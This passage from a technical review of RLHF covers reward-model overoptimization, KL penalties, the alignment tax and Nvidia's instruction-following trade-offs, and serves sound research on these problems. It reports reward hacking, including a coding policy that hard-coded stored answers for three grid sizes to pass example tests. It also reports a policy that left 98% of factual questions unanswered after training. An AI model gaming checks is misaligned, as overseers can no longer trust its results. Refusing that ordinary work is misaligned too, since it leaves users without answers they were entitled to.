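A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. Pre-PPO had removed some mathematics and logic prompts as well as creative ones, and restoring the mathematics and logic prompts slightly improved the results. The reward model had correct answers for those prompts but not for the creative ones, so most of the harm probably came from the creative prompts. Training curves showed a similar pattern. Scores rose throughout training on tasks checked by programs, but only until about step 2,800 on tasks with known answers and about step 2,100 on the remaining tasks.

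The team did not test a random 10% of the new prompts, so some of the benefit could come from simply adding fewer prompts. A low score could mean either that the prompt is hard or that the reward model undervalues good responses. Favoring hard prompts might not help DPO either. According to Shen and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that overly difficult examples made DPO worse.

### Keeping mathematics away from the reward model

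While developing Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found that training often became unstable or collapsed when prompts differed from the reward model's training data, because its scores for the responses were misleading. They therefore took the prompts for training the policy from the reward model's preference dataset.

They also removed the mathematics prompts that had lowered their AIME 2025 score by 2%. If those prompts came from the same preference dataset, the reward model had already been trained on them, so unfamiliarity didn't cause the drop. Wang's team thought the reward model's scores might be less reliable than those of a program that checks the answer.

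The first preference training stage used no mathematics or programming prompts, but it still improved the 8B model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. Its score rose from 72.8 to 75.0 on AIME 2025 and from 59.2 to 70.2 on LiveCodeBench v5. The team trained on mathematics and programming prompts in later stages, where programs could check the answers. After the final stage, the model scored 80.1 on AIME 2025 and 74.3 on LiveCodeBench v5. These later gains come from several stages, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the reward.

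### More responses to the same prompts

A team can also have the policy write more responses to each existing prompt. Hou and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt with PPO. Most of the improvement came between one and four. Going from four to 16 raised the average of their five main benchmarks by 0.7 points with the 9B reward model and by 0.1 with the 32B one. Scores on AlignBench, the general chat benchmark, fell significantly at 16. The researchers used larger batches to keep the number of updates constant, so some of the early gain may come from batch size.

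In a more limited test, Ivison's group found no benefit from extra responses. The average score was 61.7 with the default of one response per prompt and 61.4 with four. However, the policy in the four-response run also learned from slightly outdated responses.

Adding new prompts didn't help Hou and colleagues much either. They collected more than 200,000 policy prompts and tested the policy as it trained on them. MATH and LiveCodeBench scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising. This experiment can't separate the effect of new prompts from that of longer training.

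Training the reward model on more prompts clearly helped. On mathematics, with the same amount of training data, Hou's group got better best-of-N results by adding new questions than by adding more solutions to existing ones. The team recommends collecting as many diverse prompts as possible for the reward model, but a moderate number of high-quality ones for the policy.

### When a new prompt helps

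In these experiments, new prompts mostly helped when the reward model or a program could reliably rank the policy's responses to them. For example, suppose a policy has four equally likely answers to a mathematics question, two short and correct and two long and wrong. A reward model that favours length gives the correct answers scores of 0.4 and 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.7.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective is then correct 12% of the time, down from 50%. If the correct answers had the two higher scores instead, the policy would be correct 88% of the time. The average reward rises by the same amount in both cases, so you can't tell from the reward alone whether the prompt is helping.

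A prompt's familiarity to the reward model is only a rough guide to whether the model's scores can be trusted. Mismatched prompts may have hurt some of the PPO runs in *RewardBench 2*, but Nvidia's mathematics prompts probably did harm even though they were familiar.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models after pre-training, applied a similar rule. Its final stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, and an 8B Skywork reward model scored the policy's new responses. This stage left out instruction-following prompts and agentic ones (those that ask the model to carry out tasks) because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints.

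Another approach is to keep the prompts but give less weight to responses with unreliable scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces SignCert-PO, which weights responses by how robust the sign of their advantage is. The sign determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. In the paper's comparison of true reward with the reward model's score, SignCert-PO prevented reward hacking and raised the true reward further.

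Programs that check answers can be unreliable too. *SimHack* (2026) predicts which coding prompts are most likely to spread reward hacking to other prompts. In one of its training environments, some of the model's programs passed only the example tests. Most of these were ordinary incorrect attempts, and far fewer had clearly hard-coded answers, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. The example ranked highest for spreading hacking was a program that was supposed to count the ways to colour a grid but returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Removing the prompts with the most frequent hacking might therefore miss the ones that spread it most.

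None of these studies directly tests whether the same new prompts help under a reliable reward and hurt under an unreliable one. The closest is the 2024 experiment that used the same GSM8k questions with four reward models.

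## How optimising harder raises some scores and lowers others

A team can optimise the policy harder without changing its data, reward model or prompts, either by training for longer or by weakening the KL penalty. Either change lets the policy reach a higher reward model score. In the 2024 study, both changes also raised some benchmark scores and lowered others.

### Each benchmark selects a different checkpoint

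Ivison and colleagues took their best Llama 2 set-up, the 13B policy trained by PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, and ran it for three epochs instead of one. Each epoch took about 950 updates. They tested the policy on the benchmarks throughout training.

| Benchmark | Score over three epochs | Checkpoint it would select |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Rose, then fell | About step 500, halfway through the first epoch |
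| GSM8k | Rose, then fell | End of the first epoch, about step 950 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Kept rising | End of the third epoch, about step 2,850, or later |
| MMLU | Barely changed | Almost any |

The study's main results come from policies trained for one epoch. In the run with the 70B reward model, GSM8k peaked at that point, while IFEval had peaked earlier and AlpacaEval 2 had not yet peaked. The benefit of the 70B reward model came largely from GSM8k, so a comparison after half an epoch or two epochs might have produced a different result. The study tracked scores during training only for the 70B run, so there is no matching curve for the 13B reward model.

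The exact position of each peak is uncertain because this was a single run and the GSM8k scores seem to come from only 200 questions. The decision to stop after one epoch is better supported, since longer training did not improve results in the team's pilot runs either.

### Weakening the KL penalty

When one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the best possible policy for the standard objective multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $\exp(0.1/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. That factor is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.05, 22 when it is 0.0325 and 22,000 when it is 0.01. A small mistake in the reward model's scores therefore does much more damage when the penalty is weak.

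Ivison's group tried these three values and 0.025 in pilot runs, and compared the 13B and 70B UltraFeedback reward models across a range of penalties. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest with the weakest penalty, as one might expect when GPT-4 both labels the preference data and judges the benchmark. As the penalty weakened, GSM8k scores fell, and the overall average with the 13B reward model dropped sharply. The 70B model was more robust and reached its best average with a weaker penalty.

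Researchers call such losses in reasoning and other abilities the "alignment tax". InstructGPT's developers found in 2022 that adjusting $\beta$ could reduce these losses but not eliminate them.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Measuring overoptimization with human ratings is expensive, because the policy's responses keep changing and each stage needs many new comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, a 6B reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.

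The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the reward keeps rising after results on other evaluations have begun to decline.

Two simple curves fitted the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

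$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The constants $a$ and $b$ (α and β in the paper) differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises and $b$ how strongly the curve bends down. Gao's group chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

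Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $a-2bd$, which gives

$$d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, which gives

$$d^*=\exp\!\Big(\frac{a}{b}-1\Big),\qquad R^*=b\,d^*$$

The best-of-N curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Beyond these points, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation.

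#### Larger reward models and more data

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size of reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The table shows the effect using hypothetical values, with $a$ set to 1 for both reward models and $b$ set to 0.5 for the smaller one and 0.4 for the larger.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold gain, smaller reward model | Gold gain, larger reward model |
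|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 100.0 | 10.00 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

Reducing $b$ by a fifth raises the peak by about a third and moves it from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1. A penalty that suits the larger reward model would let the policy go well past its peak if used with the smaller one. The 2024 study's KL sweep shows this pattern on real benchmarks.

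More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although $a$ and $b$ changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a paper from MIT, derives from theory a rule that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

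Gao's group also compared two policy sizes. The 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Raychev's group later found that larger story-writing policies peaked after fewer updates, though the number of updates is a different measure of how far training has gone than KL divergence.

In Gao's PPO runs, the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that PPO moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N does for a similar improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

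Policies trained with DPO can be overoptimized too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted DPO and similar methods well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula remains uncertain. Correcting the training objective for response length did not reduce overoptimization and might have made it worse.

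### Why the gold score turns down

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected gold gain is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{gold}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var(gold)}}{\mathrm{Var(gold)}+\mathrm{Var(noise)}}\;\Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}}$$

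If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises by 0.75 points for each point the proxy score gains. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

Gao's group thinks the fall occurs mainly because the policy starts writing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps doing so even when the policy's answers are far too long. On this view, a larger reward model has a lower $b$ because it scores responses unlike its training data more accurately.

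*Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines which errors do the most harm, using a theoretical model in which the proxy misjudges only part of the quality range. When the errors affect the best responses, results can look acceptable at a low KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. This makes sense because harder optimisation concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses. A reward model could therefore judge most pairs correctly and still fail on the responses that the policy eventually favours.

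### A plateau instead of a collapse

The newest results show a milder form of the problem. In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used Gao's design with policies and proxies built from Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their gold score was the average of two 8B Skywork reward models. They trained each policy for 600 updates with RLOO and a KL coefficient of 0.005, then measured how much of the proxy's gain the gold score failed to match:

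$$\text{unmatched share}=1-\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{gold}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}}}$$

The share of the proxy gain not matched by a gold gain was 41–43% for the Qwen policies and 61–66% for the Llama policies. At an unmatched share of 41%, for example, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations comes with a gold gain of 1.18. In one Qwen run, the unmatched share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, while the gold score levelled off after step 370. In every run, the gold score ended within 0.10 standard deviations of its peak.

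Wang and Du's team credits the KL penalty for this plateau, but the evidence is thin. The single run with a much weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, which is within the range of the main runs. Longer training might also have given a different result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the gold score of a 1B Pythia policy trained for 2,000 steps collapsed despite a stronger penalty of 0.01.

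More preference data helped. With best-of-64, the unmatched share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

### What the countermeasures cost

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, covers limits on policy drift, early stopping and estimates of the reward model's uncertainty. It points out that optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable reward. Limiting drift with a KL penalty also leaves the policy less room to explore, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes. Other approaches typically need more data, models or training stages, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

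Two common measures, a length penalty and using the lower score from two different reward models, both reduced win rates in tests by Wang, Du and colleagues. They trained a Qwen policy with a Qwen reward model and had two Gemma 4 models compare its responses with the SFT model's. The policy won 66.6% of comparisons after ordinary training, 60.4% with the length penalty and 61.4% with the lower of the two scores. The length penalty cut responses to 152 tokens, so some of its lower win rate might be due to the judges preferring longer answers. That can't explain the other result, because those responses grew to 728 tokens.

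Checking some responses with the gold model during training worked better. Each checked response received its gold score, minus a penalty if its proxy score was much higher. Checking a random 20% of responses raised the win rate to 71.4%. Checking only those whose proxy score was well above a second reward model's score raised it to 73.1%, with about 8% of responses checked. But checking a random 2% with penalties ten times larger brought almost no benefit. In practice, a team would need a judge more reliable than its reward model and would have to pay for every check.

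The paper that introduced SignCert-PO compares it with three other countermeasures and with ordinary training, represented by Dr. GRPO. UWO uses three smaller reward models and penalises disagreement between them, BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO lowers the reward model's uncertain scores. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model scored each policy's response higher than a human-written one. TL;DR is a summarisation task, and AlpacaFarm consists of general user requests.

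| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
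| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both policies worse than the SFT model. UWO roughly restored the SFT score there, but did worse than ordinary training in all four summarisation tests. BSPO gave the best result for one Qwen model but lowered the larger one's score by 27 points. SignCert-PO had the highest score in five of the six tests, though some of its leads are within the variation between runs. The team also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which isn't available in real training.

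BSPO took 25–32% longer per training step than Dr. GRPO, and AdvPO took 45–53% longer. SignCert-PO added almost no time, but its advantage shrank as the reward model's preference data grew. It still needed a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when the KL coefficient was only 0.001.

Early stopping needs no extra training, but it requires knowing when to stop. With Pythia 1B, the gold score under ordinary training peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. Stopping there would have prevented the collapse, but SignCert-PO still finished with a higher gold score. Without a gold score, a team has to watch benchmarks, and in the three-epoch run the best stopping point differed greatly from one benchmark to another.

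### One gold score, many benchmarks

A gold score combines everything it measures into one number, so it can rise while an important ability disappears. The Llama policy that Wang, Du and colleagues trained with a Llama reward model ended with a higher gold score than its SFT starting point, but its share of correct answers to neutral factual questions fell from 35% to 2%. It left 98% of these questions unanswered, up from 21%, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

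Although the same policy had become much worse on a test of factual knowledge, it had become much better on a test of fabrication. When asked about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, it invented details 30% of the time, down from 95%. The rise in gold score doesn't show either change, partly because the gold score was measured on UltraFeedback prompts, which rarely include questions of this kind.

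Gao's group also acknowledges that the gold model itself may differ from what people want. An experiment can't detect that difference if it treats the gold model's score as the truth. Fitting a better curve also wouldn't determine how much mathematics performance a team should give up for better chat.

The choice of checkpoint depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. In the 2024 study's overall average, a 3-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 exactly offsets a 2-point loss on GSM8k. If a team weighted all 11 benchmarks equally, a 2-point gain would be enough to offset the same loss, so the team might choose a later checkpoint from the same run.

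## How the choice of reward sets one benchmark against another

Stopping a run earlier doesn't help much when the reward itself causes a benchmark score to drop. A policy trained on a reward that favours one quality and ignores another can get worse at the second even when the reward model works as intended. This may be why the 2024 data mixture raised AlpacaEval 2 scores but lowered GSM8K scores, and why PPO models were less truthful than DPO models on most datasets. Two other cases involve larger drops, and the published scores give more evidence about their causes.

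### Chatbot Arena votes and safety

On the Chatbot Arena website, volunteers enter any prompt they like, read two models' answers and vote for the better one. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B on two collections of these votes.

| Category | SFT model | DPO, 2023 votes | PPO, 2023 votes | DPO, 2024 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.1 |
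| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 37.7 |
| Overall average | 56.8 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 51.5 |

They attribute the safety loss to the volunteers generally preferring more toxic responses. They infer this from the scores and don't report checking the votes themselves. Volunteers who simply dislike refusals could produce the same scores.

The safety score averages ToxiGen, which counts toxic completions of hateful text, and XSTest, which measures refusals with an F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unsafe prompts refused. A model that answers all 450 XSTest prompts scores 0, while one that refuses them all scores 62, so the metric penalizes answering everything much more than refusing everything.

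The SFT model scores 85.3 on XSTest, which implies it avoids toxic text on about 98% of ToxiGen prompts. The study doesn't give separate scores for the Chatbot Arena runs, but the averages imply what would have happened if only one benchmark had changed.

| If only this benchmark changed | DPO, 2023 votes | DPO, 2024 votes |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Toxic text on 51% of prompts | Toxic text on 69% of prompts |
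| XSTest | F1 of 36, for example from refusing 22% of unsafe prompts and no safe ones | F1 of 18, for example from refusing 10% of unsafe prompts and no safe ones |

The whole drop could therefore come from fewer refusals, with no increase in toxic text on ToxiGen. Even if toxic text did increase, that wouldn't prove that volunteers like toxicity. The model's task on ToxiGen is to continue a hateful passage, so a model that has learned to do whatever the user asks will write more toxic text. Volunteers could teach a model to comply in this way by voting for whichever model answered the question.

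Human labels don't always reduce safety. HH-RLHF was built to teach harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and DPO on it raised safety to 93.1. Some of the trade-off also appears when GPT-4 labels the pairs instead of volunteers. When Ivison's group trained on only the UltraFeedback prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, the model had the best instruction following of the six prompt subsets and the worst safety, at 87.5. That safety loss was only about a sixth of the loss from the 2023 votes, so the prompts can't explain all of the larger loss.

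PPO lost half as much safety as DPO on the same 2023 votes. This result fits either explanation, that the volunteers disliked refusals or that they preferred toxic responses, because PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the policy generates one, and the SFT model rarely did. A better test would be to retrain without the pairs in which exactly one response is a refusal. If safety recovered, the dislike of refusals would be the more likely cause. The claim that the volunteers prefer toxic responses remains a guess until someone runs such a test.

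### Better answers that break the rules

The second case comes from Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models of December 2025. Wang and colleagues trained three of them with GRPO and a 72B reward model. One is a "unified" model that can answer with or without a thinking step, and the other two always use one. The table shows their scores after SFT and then after RLHF.

| Benchmark | 8B unified | 8B thinking-only | 14B thinking-only |
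|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 → 90.1 | 71.7 → 89.9 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| IFEval | 70.8 → 50.1 | 66.3 → 45.5 | 69.8 → 56.2 |
| IFBench | 21.2 → 24.5 | 23.2 → 23.9 | 24.3 → 25.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.2 | 56.7 → 67.3 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.5 → 66.8 | 64.2 → 67.3 | 68.3 → 71.3 |
| MMLU | 83.0 → 83.1 | 83.6 → 83.9 | 84.9 → 85.2 |

Scores improved on almost every test but fell on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions. Testing the unified model without thinking on IFEval and with thinking on the other tests doesn't explain the drop, because the 8B thinking-only model's score fell just as much.

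The scoring rule makes the loss look larger because a response passes only if it meets every demand in the prompt. Suppose each prompt contained two demands, and the model met each one independently 84% of the time. It would pass 71% of prompts. If its success rate on single demands fell 13 points, to 71%, its pass rate would fall about 20 points, to 50%.

Wang's team attributes the loss to RLHF prompts that resembled those in IFEval and to a reward model that encouraged qualities people like, which can conflict with strict demands. The policy was therefore trained on requests like IFEval's with a reward that didn't reliably measure whether it had obeyed them. Training also discouraged long-winded answers, so the policy may have fallen short of minimum lengths more often, though the paper doesn't break the loss down by type of demand.

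IFBench tests the same skill with 58 new kinds of demand, and its scores rose slightly. This rise doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation, because the models had passed less than a quarter of IFBench prompts before RLHF, so their scores had much less room to fall.

### Rewarding quality only when the response obeys

Training with the rule checker as the reward improves obedience, but in early experiments it lowered ArenaHard scores. If the prompt asks for a summary within 300 words, a bad summary of 150 words gets full marks. For the thinking-only models, the team therefore combined the checker with the reward model:

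$$r_i=\begin{cases}R_{\mathrm{IF}}(o_i)+\sigma\big(\hat R_{\mathrm{RM}}(o_i)\big) & \text{if } R_{\mathrm{IF}}(o_i)=1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_{\mathrm{IF}}(o_i)$ is 1 if response $o_i$ meets all the demands and 0 otherwise. $\hat R_{\mathrm{RM}}(o_i)$ is the reward model's score, normalised within the group as in GRPO. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the quality bonus between 0 and 1.

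Suppose the policy writes three summaries for the 300-word prompt. The reward model scores them 2, −1 and 5, for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.45.

| | Good, 280 words | Poor, 150 words | Excellent, 340 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Normalised score | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| Obeys the limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combined reward | 1.50 | 1.23 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage, reward model alone | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
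| GRPO advantage, checker alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| GRPO advantage, combined reward | 0.91 | 0.49 | −1.39 |

Training with the reward model alone favours the summary that exceeds the length limit, while training with the checker alone reinforces the good and poor summaries equally. The combined reward scores the good summary highest and still pushes the policy away from the one that is too long.

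The poor summary still gets a positive advantage, because the only response that scored lower broke the rule. Once every response in a group follows the rule, the checker adds 1 to each reward, so quality alone determines the advantages, and the poor summary would fall below the group's mean.

After this training, IFEval rose from 45.5 to 83.3 for the 8B thinking-only model and from 56.2 to 81.3 for the 14B one. ArenaHard fell by 3.6 and 2.9 points, much less than RLHF had added. The paper doesn't give scores for training with the checker alone, so it's unclear how much of the ArenaHard gain the combined reward preserved.

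### Training the unified model in one mode

For the unified model, Wang's team instead kept the two kinds of training partly separate. RLHF split the prompts in each batch evenly between thinking and non-thinking modes. Instruction-following training then used only non-thinking mode, with rewards from the rule checker.

| Benchmark | After RLHF | After instruction-following training | Final model |
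|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 50.1 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |

The improvement carried over to the other mode, where IFEval reached 85.3 after instruction-following training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model writes fewer poor responses when it answers without thinking, so it has fewer chances to exploit the checker, but they haven't tested this directly. Instruction-following training gave much worse results when it was done before RLHF.

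The unified model seems to have balanced the two goals better than the 8B thinking-only model, which finished at 83.7 on IFEval and 85.8 on ArenaHard. But much of the unified model's lead on IFEval comes from the mode used for the test. When both models were tested in thinking mode, the gap after instruction-following training was only 2 points.

Some of the IFEval gain also reflects practice on the benchmark's own kinds of demand, because the team built much of its training data from IFEval's list. The 16-point gain on IFBench is better evidence of a general improvement, since the training data left out that benchmark's test demands. The repair also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by 3.3 points, and the later stages recovered only part of that loss.

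Nvidia reversed the order in its next models, putting instruction-following training first, with thinking and without a reward model, and RLHF later (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026). The team found that RLHF with a generative reward model had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores, so RLHF could repair the damage to ArenaHard scores without undoing the earlier gain. Wang's team had suggested in the first paper that a large generative reward model might solve the problem. The new result supports that idea but doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because the SFT data and training tasks had also changed.

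Nvidia also added a stage that trains one policy on the strengths of several earlier ones. For each kind of task, the team picks the checkpoint that did best on it as a teacher. The policy writes a response $y$ to prompt $x$, and each token $y_t$ receives the advantage

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69, and the update makes that token more likely. A checkpoint that is excellent at one task and poor at others can still be useful, because it serves as the teacher only for the task it does well.

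### What style control can't correct

The ArenaHard gains also depend on the judge, which was GPT-4 Turbo in these tests. LLM judges tend to favour long answers and formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. A policy can exploit this by writing longer answers, as Nvidia's policy did when a 7B reward model scored it.

Length and style controls try to estimate how much of the judge's preference comes from presentation. In simplified form, they assume that the tested model beats a fixed rival with probability

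$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(q+\gamma s)$$

Here $s$ is the difference in style between the two answers, $\gamma$ is how strongly that difference affects the judge, and $q$ is the remaining advantage of the tested model. Once $q$ and $\gamma$ have been fitted to many verdicts, the corrected win rate is $\sigma(q)$, the rate expected for answers with the same style. Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons, so $q+\gamma s$ is about 0.85. If style accounts for 0.40 of this, the corrected win rate is $\sigma(0.45)$, or 61%. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, while style control on ArenaHard also corrects for formatting.

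In two runs that trained the unified model with the 72B reward model, style control lowered the ArenaHard scores by 0.9 and 1.7 points, compared with 2 to 5 points in Nvidia's runs with the 7B reward model. The second of the two runs used nearly the same recipe as the final RLHF stage and scored 91.0 without style control and 89.4 with it. The 20.1-point gain in the main results is not corrected for style. Style probably explains little of the trained model's score, but calculating the corrected gain would also require the SFT model's corrected score.

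This kind of correction removes only the features it measures, so a confident tone, flattery or a favourite opening phrase would still count towards $q$. It can also remove too much, because more thorough answers are often longer and the regression can't fully separate the extra content from the extra words.

Length correction also can't help the judge detect errors, so an answer keeps its advantage if the judge misses a false claim or a violated word limit. In the 2024 study's three-epoch run, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising despite the length correction, while IFEval scores fell. Ivison and colleagues therefore warn against evaluating models only with LLM judges.

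### The alignment tax since 2022

The drop in Nvidia's IFEval score is a recent example of the alignment tax that InstructGPT's developers, Ouyang and colleagues, faced in 2022. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that people preferred InstructGPT's responses, but the model did worse on some public language tests. Besides adjusting the KL penalty, the developers mixed text from the model's original training into PPO, so that each update also trained the model on next-token prediction.

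Later work found similar losses. According to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report said that RLHF worsened exam results unless the developers worked to prevent it. The paper also reports that Lin and colleagues (2024) saw scores on factual benchmarks fall further as the strength of the RLHF reward increased.

The 2025 survey argues that some loss is mathematically necessary, because the best policy under the standard objective concentrates its probability on high-scoring responses. On this view, training must remove the rare responses that contain diverse reasoning and obscure facts.

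The formula for the best policy implies that the policy loses rare knowledge only when the reward undervalues it. Suppose the reference policy gives an obscure but correct answer 10% of the time and a vague one otherwise, with $\beta$ at 0.1. If the correct answer scores 0.2 higher than the vague one, the best policy gives it 45% of the time. If it scores 0.2 lower, the share falls to 1.5%.

The loss varies a lot across recent measurements. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either all the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF or a random subset of them. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) added an adapter with adjustable strength to models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then raised that strength from 0 to 2. The table shows the change in each score.

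| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Intended improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all helpfulness pairs | −2.6 | −8.6 | −9.9 | Alignment score +3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, random subset | −0.6 | −1.7 | −0.4 | Alignment score +3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stronger adapter | +0.2 | −2.3 | – | TruthfulQA +6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, stronger adapter | −2.1 | −16.7 | – | TruthfulQA +4.7 |

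The random subset produced 84% of the alignment gain with 39% of the average loss in general ability. In this experiment, the additional training caused most of the loss but added little to the alignment score. The adapter results also differ greatly between models. The paper describes the loss of reasoning as slight, which fits Llama but not Qwen, whose GSM8K score fell from 82.2 to 65.5. These tests used no worked examples, so a change in how Qwen presented its answers could explain some of the drop.

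Preference training can also improve reasoning. It raised the scores of Nvidia's models on LiveCodeBench and GPQA, and the team got better results from mathematics training by starting from the RLHF model instead of the SFT model.

Shorter reasoning seems to explain part of the coding gain. RLHF sharply reduced reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. But shorter reasoning isn't enough by itself, since instruction-following training cut the reasoning by another 20% and accuracy fell by half a point. Later programming training made the reasoning much longer and raised accuracy again. These results fit the team's view that RLHF helps by cutting repetition.

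The starting model may therefore determine whether RLHF lowers or raises scores on other benchmarks. Nvidia's models came straight from SFT and had obvious faults that a general preference reward could fix. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been through preference training, so it may have had fewer faults to fix and more to lose from further training on an older dataset. This is a guess, because no experiment here varies only the starting model.

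*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* offers another counterexample. Reasoning models did better than their base models at recalling structured knowledge, where finding the answer takes a systematic search. Further training therefore needn't make knowledge harder to retrieve, but this result doesn't show what effect a reward based on human preferences would have.

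### Losses hidden in an average

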